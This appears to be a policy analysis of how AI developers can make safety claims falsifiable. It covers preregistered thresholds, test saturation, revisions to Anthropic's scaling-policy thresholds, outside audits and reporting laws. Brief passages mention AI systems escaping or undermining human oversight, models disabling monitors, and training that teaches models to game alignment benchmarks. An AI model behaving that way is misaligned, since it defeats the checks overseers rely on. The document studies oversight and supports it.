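One critic in 2025 thought it should be easy for companies to explain what would change their minds. Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the companies. They argue that the science of evaluation is young and that developers may reasonably be unsure how to interpret each piece of evidence or how much weight to give it. A company that weighs all its evidence together will find it harder to state in advance how it will judge the results than a company that relies on one test.

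Reed and colleagues propose that developers publish *indicative thresholds*, sets of results that would suggest a risk substantially higher than expected. These would not bind the developer, which could revise its interpretation as it learned more. They consider it especially important to state what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating, because a developer under pressure to release a model has more reason to overlook that evidence.

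In 2025, OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks. Reed and colleagues wanted OpenAI to share more of its thresholds and companies such as Anthropic to explain how they would combine results from different tests.

A developer with five biology tests could write this before running them: "We expect the model to pass two. If it passes four, or completes the full protocol once without help, we will provisionally treat it as above the threshold." If the model then passes four and the developer decides that one test was faulty, the developer can still judge the model to be below the threshold, but it has to explain why. Readers can then ask whether the developer would have found the same fault if the model had failed that test.

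A non-binding threshold therefore still constrains the developer somewhat, as long as the developer can't replace it unnoticed. The developer could deposit a dated copy in a public registry, as medical researchers do with trial plans. If the thresholds are sensitive, it could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a word. It could later show the document to a reviewer, who would check it against the hash.

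In OpenAI's work on forecasting misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues registered their main hypothesis in advance, so readers could see that it failed. Without the registration, the researchers could have led with the cases where their method worked.

### When a test saturates

If a model succeeds at the tasks in a test meant to rule out danger, the developer can no longer cite that test as evidence of safety, but the result does not establish that the model is dangerous. The developer should then run a harder test, or lower its confidence that the model is safe and say so.

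Automated research carries the risk that AI will speed up AI development beyond human control. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low", with noticeably less confidence, even though its best task-based tests had saturated. Keeping the rating can be reasonable if other evidence supports it. But if Anthropic had originally argued that the risk was low because the model failed these tasks, that argument would have been refuted, and the unchanged rating would have hidden the change in reasoning.

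New tests are also becoming harder to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A falsifiable verdict should therefore include a plan for when its tests saturate. For example, a developer could state that if a model scores above 90% on the main test, the verdict lapses in 60 days unless a harder test supports it.

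### When the rule itself changes

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on a rule's wording. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July. The first of these, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), reworded the definition of AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic said that readers had found the earlier wording unclear and that the new text did not significantly change the policy's substance.

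Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the current version. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways the company can now meet the threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that two years' worth of baseline progress happens in one. The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

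The threshold is defined as a doubling of the pace of progress, which requires more than doubling researchers' productivity because progress also depends on computing power. In a rough calculation, Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work by a factor of about four to nine to double overall progress. A survey in which staff reported getting twice as much done would therefore fall well short of the threshold. But the doubling is the only numerical part of the rule. Two careful people could apply it to the same data and disagree about what counts as "plausible", "substantial" or "likely".

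The company's public position changed quickly during the autumn as it revised its filings for a public share offering.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Acceleration was below a factor of two |
| 26 October | First filing | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Amended filing | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
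| 9 November | Card for Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met it, though "this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met it |

Anthropic based the final determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that this can be consistent with the card published a day earlier, because the card covered one model and the filing the direction of the company's research.

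The words "or expect" were decisive, because the evidence that a doubling had already been observed was borderline and disputed. METR considered a crossing by mid-July plausible, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not happened.

It makes sense for an early warning to take expectations into account, because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them and a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. METR (2026) made a related criticism in May, recommending that Anthropic report more leading indicators and noting that Anthropic had not accounted in its argument for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

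Anthropic's expectation that AI progress will speed up is hard for outsiders to check. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the models that would bring the speed-up or give its size or date. Anthropic could make the expectation testable by stating a probability, a size and a date, for example: "We put a 75% chance on progress between January and December 2027 being at least twice the baseline rate, as measured by our capability index." One miss would not refute a 75% forecast, but readers could compare a series of such forecasts with the results to judge whether the company's expectations deserve trust.

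It is also unclear what crossing the threshold changes. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Zinner describes plans to record critical development activity and to use AI to look for security threats from staff and models. These projects may be valuable, but committing to pursue a goal is much weaker than committing to stop training until the company reaches it. In November, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

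Crossing the threshold does not refute the claim that risk is low, which METR accepted for the July models. A developer should state one result that triggers extra precautions and another, more serious one that would overturn the low-risk claim.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February revision of Anthropic's policy, acknowledges a move away from the impression of hard commitments, and points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Mowshowitz expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that developers should sometimes relax rules, since rules that nobody can relax will be weak from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold, and thinks companies should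 sometimes honour a threshold even when they believe the case "should not count".

A developer that rewrites a threshold can reduce suspicion by applying the old and new wording to the same results. If both give the same verdict, the change was probably just a clarification in practice. If the verdicts differ, readers can see that the difference came from the wording and not from the model. This comparison also matters for the biological threshold, which in Mowshowitz's reading now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it could help create new weapons.

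### Objections to thresholds

Once a threshold is published, a company could get around it by training a model on similar questions to make it look safer, testing it less thoroughly, or improving abilities that the threshold doesn't cover. The last is a concern about a recent proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

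In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds on behalf of Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable.

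A developer that announces its tests in advance can tune its model to pass them. This is harder when it uses several measures, or when an outside party withholds some tests until the model is finished. Verbal arguments have the same problem. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's case against its eight listed pathways to catastrophe is weak evidence about unexpected threats, unless the company developed its defences without those eight in mind.

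A better reason for caution is that the science is immature. A threshold chosen too early may turn out to be impossible to reach, as in Anthropic's trial, or so low that harmless models cross it. A company that had committed to such a threshold would have to accept a pointless delay or break its promise. Indicative thresholds avoid most of this problem, and other developers can at least learn something from a mistake in a published threshold.

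Defenders of holistic judgement can also point to cases where it worked. METR accepted Anthropic's verdict on automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Ignoring this evidence because nobody had listed it beforehand would have been unreasonable. But the same flexibility makes it easy for a team that wants to release a model to give less weight to the one worrying result.

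As a compromise, testers could add precautions on their own judgement but remove them only after explaining why in public. If a model stays below every threshold but still alarms its testers, they can treat it as dangerous immediately. If it crosses a threshold and they think the result is misleading, the precautions apply until they have published their reasons. Before testing begins, the team could also write down its verdict for three or four imaginary sets of results, including some in which the results conflict. If the team would approve the model in every case, the tests are not informing its decision.

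### Whether evidence should come first

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the discussion about verifying safety claims is premature. Cotra focuses on loss of control, the risk that AI systems will escape or undermine human oversight. Companies' claims about this risk are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

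An auditor who confirmed such claims would add little. Cotra most wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Investigators would form specific hypotheses about the risk and look for creative ways to test them, as scientists do. Other companies could then copy the methods that work, outside scientists with different incentives could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the investigators were any good. Cotra hopes this will eventually lead to industry-wide technical standards.

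If nobody knows which measurements predict loss of control, a precise threshold for one of them could create confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. This is a strong argument against certifying broad verdicts now, but it applies less well to narrower claims. Hong and colleagues could define success, choose a comparison group and register a primary outcome for their laboratory trial, even though experts still disagree about the overall danger from biological misuse.

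People tend to find that new facts support what they already believed, so if evidence is published without prior predictions, a company and its critics could read the same 200 transcripts and each feel vindicated. Cotra's investigators would avoid some of this by operationalising their hypotheses, which means choosing an outcome, a set of tasks and a way to tell success from failure. For loss of control, this work can start with small claims, such as how often a model disables a monitor in a given environment, before anyone can state what would refute "the risk is low".

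### One vague verdict rewritten

The claim "The model does not give meaningful help to novices" is almost impossible to refute, because the developer can decide after seeing the results what counts as help, who counts as a novice and how much help is meaningful. A developer could instead write, to use an invented figure, "With its safeguards off, Model X raises the share of novices who complete our laboratory task by less than 10 percentage points, compared with internet access alone."

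It would register the details before the trial:

- **Outcome:** completing all five steps of a harmless task within six weeks. The task requires many of the skills needed to make a known biological weapon, and the judges do not know who used the model.
- **Population:** 400 adults with no laboratory training, half of them randomly assigned to the model and half to the internet without AI.
- **Elicitation:** a day of training in how to question the model and check its answers, with unlimited use and the best available tools.
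- **Threshold:** a gain of 10 points. The result supports the claim if the whole 95% interval for the gain is below 10, refutes it if the whole interval is above 10, and otherwise leaves it open.
- **Decision rule:** stronger protections apply unless the trial supports the claim and a panel of outside biologists finds no serious reason to doubt it.
- **Scope:** this version of Model X, for six months or until the developer gives it major new tools.

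Another 50 novices would do the task with advice from an experienced biologist, as a check on the trial itself. If even expert advice makes no difference, the task can't detect useful help, and the trial neither supports nor overturns the claim, however the other groups perform.

| Completed with the model | Completed with the internet only | Gain in points (95% interval) | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
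| 24 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 2 (−4.2 to 8.3) | Supports it, if expert advice helped |
| 34 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 7 (0.3 to 13.8) | Leaves it open |
| 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 20 (12.3 to 27.5) | Refutes it, if the trial was sound |
| 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | Leaves it open, if expert advice also failed |

In the second row, the model almost certainly helped, since the interval excludes zero, but the improvement could be above or below the threshold. The last row has the narrowest interval and would look like the strongest evidence of safety if the trial had not included a group with expert advice. A much smaller trial would also leave the claim open. With one success in each of two groups of ten, the interval would run from about 32 points worse to 32 points better.

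If the model gave no help and the true success rate was 10% in both groups, a trial with 200 people per group would have roughly a 90% chance of supporting the claim that the model raises the success rate by less than 10 percentage points. The 10-point threshold is a judgement about acceptable harm, and some readers will reject it. A rise from 10% to 19% would satisfy the claim while nearly doubling the number of people who succeed. A five-point threshold would require about four times as many participants for the same chance of supporting the claim.

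After the result in the second row, the developer could no longer write that the model gives no meaningful help. The developer could instead write: "The model helped novices in our trial. We could not establish that the gain was below 10 points, so we have applied the stronger protections."

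## Withheld evidence, outside review and reporting rules

A developer that registers a precise threshold in advance may still be unable to publish the test it applies to. A benchmark on biological weapons may contain usable instructions, and a full account of successful jailbreaks could help attackers repeat them. Readers therefore need to know which details a developer has good reason to withhold, and whether anyone outside the company has seen them.

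### Which details are dangerous

The strongest reason to withhold evidence is that publishing it could be dangerous. Another is *contamination*, which happens when test questions end up in a later model's training data and raise its score without improving the ability the test measures. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as their training data.

None of these reasons applies to every part of an evaluation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators who withhold a hazardous dataset explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps add harmless synthetic examples. The next table applies the same idea to other details.

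| Detail | Risk of publishing it | What a developer can publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about making weapons | High | Topics, number of questions, a redacted example |
| Jailbreaks that still work | High until the developer fixes them | Number tried, number that worked, general type |
| Prompts and tools used to raise a dangerous score | Moderate | Hours of effort, kinds of tools |
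| Questions reserved for future tests | Contamination | Number of questions, results on them |
| Sample size, interval, grader error rates | Usually very low | No substitute needed |

The last row has exceptions. A safeguard's miss rate for one named kind of jailbreak could show attackers where to concentrate. A large denominator can also be commercially sensitive, because the number of outputs a company monitors reveals how much people use its models. The company could give a range instead of the exact number.

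Testers can check for contamination by keeping some tasks private. SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on such a holdout set with their scores on its other tasks. Suppose a model passes 160 of 200 shared tasks (80%) and 65 of 100 held-out tasks (65%). The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 26 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The held-out tasks might be harder, which the tester could check with an older model that had seen neither set. With only 20 held-out tasks and the same 65% score, the interval would run from −3 to 37 points, so chance could explain the gap. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially, since developers can use the published part to generate similar training material.

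SecureBio also gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train for particular tasks. A tester could add the counts needed for a paired comparison of two models without revealing anything about any individual task.

### Sorting information by hazard, or claims by access

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by how much harm it could do. It says everyone should normally see the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings, how the evaluators analysed the data, and the study's limitations, including its statistical power. The Forum also wants evaluators to publish human baselines and one example question from each benchmark, redacted if necessary. Its members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose spring 2025 reports contained no example questions.

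Detailed threat models and methods are shared only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets are shared only with the few parties who need them to make decisions. On the Forum's account, then, secrecy is a weak reason for omitting most of the statistics discussed so far.

The Forum's treatment of elicitation is more debatable. It would share details of how testers enhanced a model only with trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts would publish them. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the capability or because testers did a poor job of eliciting it. The Forum suggests that developers might at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, which would help.

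It also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private. Hong and colleagues, however, published a full account of their laboratory trial because they had used harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones. Developers can often avoid having to withhold their methods by choosing such tasks when they design a study.

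Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by who can inspect the evidence. Their proposal for NeurIPS papers would require claims to be weaker when access to the evidence is narrower.

| Tier | Who can inspect the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
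| Restricted | Nobody outside | Context only; no verdict on a threshold or a release |

Authors would list every safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it, the tier they want and any uncertainty that limited access creates. Reviewers could reject that tier, since authors might otherwise label evidence dangerous to avoid scrutiny.

The two schemes treat the same evidence differently. Suppose a developer has a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and its model scores 61%. Under the Forum's tiers, the developer could publish the score, the human baseline and a redacted question, and conclude that the model is below its threshold. Under the other proposal, it could draw that conclusion only if outsiders had inspected the questions in confidence. Otherwise, it could mention the test but not base its conclusion on it.

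The second approach is better for reassuring claims, but its restricted tier also rules out concluding that a model has *crossed* a threshold. A developer with alarming evidence that it can't safely show to anyone should still be able to issue a warning and act on it, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed catastrophe. The Forum reports that some experts draw this distinction and want more transparency when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. If the model has the ability, they accept that the public may learn little beyond the overall risk level.

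### What an outside reviewer can attest to

"Independently reviewed" can mean anything from reading a draft to months of testing inside the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions in a standard called AEF-1, last updated in December 2025. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, these conditions include:

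- at least the freedom to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally access to its internals
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, names the versions it received, and reports when its access was inadequate. It sometimes accepts money from developers to cover costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Developers could easily do the same in their own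 reports.

These conditions protect the reviewer's independence but don't guarantee a good test. For instance, SecureBio's list of what it discloses covers tools, settings and results, but not uncertainty intervals.

A long list of participants is also weak evidence of independent checking, so readers need to know who ran the tests and who could have repeated them. In a 2025 exercise by an international network of government institutes, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run any of the models itself, although they caution that such work may have gone unreported. The automated graders were least reliable in Kiswahili.

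Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that go well beyond tests of single models. Auditors would have secure access to confidential records and staff, verify the company's claims, and compare its practices with outside standards as well as its own policies. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still take much of the company's information on trust. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access and covers the whole organisation. The two upper levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

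What a reader still has to trust depends on what the reviewer saw.

| What the reviewer did | What the reviewer can attest to | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | The reasoning is coherent | The data are correct and complete |
| Compared the report with the developer's records | The figures and redactions are fair | The records are complete |
| Ran separate tests | The model's results in a stated set-up | The released model is the same and behaves the same way in use |
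| Worked inside the company with full access | How staff reached the decision, and what they left out | Nobody hid records or put pressure on the reviewer |

The difference between the second and fourth rows can be large. Suppose a developer left 5% of its test runs out of a report. A reviewer with the complete log who checked 60 random runs against the report would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. A reviewer who saw only the runs the developer supplied could check thousands without finding an omission.

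In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators inside their companies access similar to that of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that confidentiality agreements and limits on copying may be necessary, but warns that too much control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine their independence.

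Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing and to be free to conclude that they had too little evidence. Otherwise, a company that expected a bad result could withhold the relevant records and hope to pass. They also want each finding to apply only to the version and use the evaluators examined.

### What the rules require in numbers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires the most detail. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter sends the EU's AI Office a model report with all the evaluation results relevant to the severe risks the Code covers. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities, and must compare the scores with those of other versions of the model and, where applicable, with human baselines. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions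 under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test was like, but they are a poor check on the grading. If a grader misgrades 10% of transcripts, there is a 59% chance that it graded all five correctly. The Code lets developers express risk estimates in words, and its list of contents for a model report doesn't explicitly include uncertainty intervals or grader error rates.

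Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluations follow protocols "reflecting the state of the art". The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may see much less than the AI Office does, because developers publish only a summarised report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

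Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures. The Code does ask developers to give outside evaluators free access. In comments on draft EU rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed provisions that would also give the Commission access to model weights and to everything a developer's own employees can use.

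California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish "summaries" of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers can publish all of this in a system card. They are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could arguably comply by writing that it had assessed the risks, found them low and consulted one outside evaluator.

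New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires "summaries", and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. But New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office might be able to require sample sizes or intervals by regulation.

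Both states prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Both also allow redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A developer has to describe the kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, which an investigator could later compare with the redacted one.

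The Canadian institute's guidance, which is only advisory, is the clearest about statistics. It proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". It also recommends that evaluators describe any automated grader and how far people checked it, but it doesn't ask them to report missed cases and false alarms separately.

| Rule | Uncertainty | Comparators | Methods | Force and enforcement | Status in late 2026 |
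|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assumptions about use; no named interval | Human baselines where applicable, other versions | Detailed | Voluntary to sign; the Commission enforces the Act behind it | In use |
| SB 53 | Not specified | Not specified | Summary | Binding; California's Attorney General | In force |
| RAISE Act | Not specified | Not specified | Summary | Binding; New York's Attorney General and the new office | Starts 1 January 2027 |
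| Canadian guidance | Confidence intervals | Other models' results, to spot saturated tests | Detailed | Advisory; no enforcement | Published |

In North America, statistical detail appears in voluntary documents, including NIST's drafts on evaluation, but not in the laws that bind developers.

Laws are starting to require outside review. Of the enacted US laws that Kalkar and colleagues compare, only Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, every year from 2028. California's SB 813 lets the state approve verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to hire one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

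### What reporting duties cost

Adding statistics to important claims would add fairly little length to a system card. If a card made 40 such claims and the developer added 30 words of statistics to each, the card would grow by 1,200 words, about 4% of the average length that Campsie and colleagues found.

The delay a reporting rule causes depends on whether the developer already has the numbers. Calculating an interval from existing results takes minutes. Measuring a grader's specificity on 5,000 conversations, at three minutes each, would take 250 hours, or about a week for six reviewers. An uplift trial can take months. A rule could reasonably require intervals for every important claim, grader specificity where a verdict depends on an automated grader, and uplift trials only for the most serious risks.

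The effect of legal caution is harder to predict. The ban on misleading statements may encourage companies to use numbers, since "no failures in 200 attempts" is easier to defend than "robust". But both state laws also require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A breach is much easier to show if a company promised to delay a release when a model completes a dangerous task in more than 5% of runs than if it promised "appropriate measures" for "concerning" results. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

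New York's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That is about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may worry companies more. Nobody appears to have tested whether safety reports became vaguer after SB 53 took effect, but researchers could compare the wording of frameworks and system cards from before and after January 2026.

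Standardizing audits and reports also carries risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and the Canadian institute thinks overly rigid reporting could encourage companies to game it. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own framework may make a weak framework look officially approved.

A form can also make a poor test look sound. Suppose it has a yes-or-no question about whether the developer compared its automated grader with human reviewers. The developer ticks "yes" after checking 20 transcripts and finding that the grader and reviewers agreed on all of them. The true rate of agreement could still be as low as 83% (the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval), or about one disagreement in every six transcripts. If the form instead had spaces for the number of transcripts checked and the number of agreements, it would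 take no longer to complete, and readers could see how weak the evidence was.
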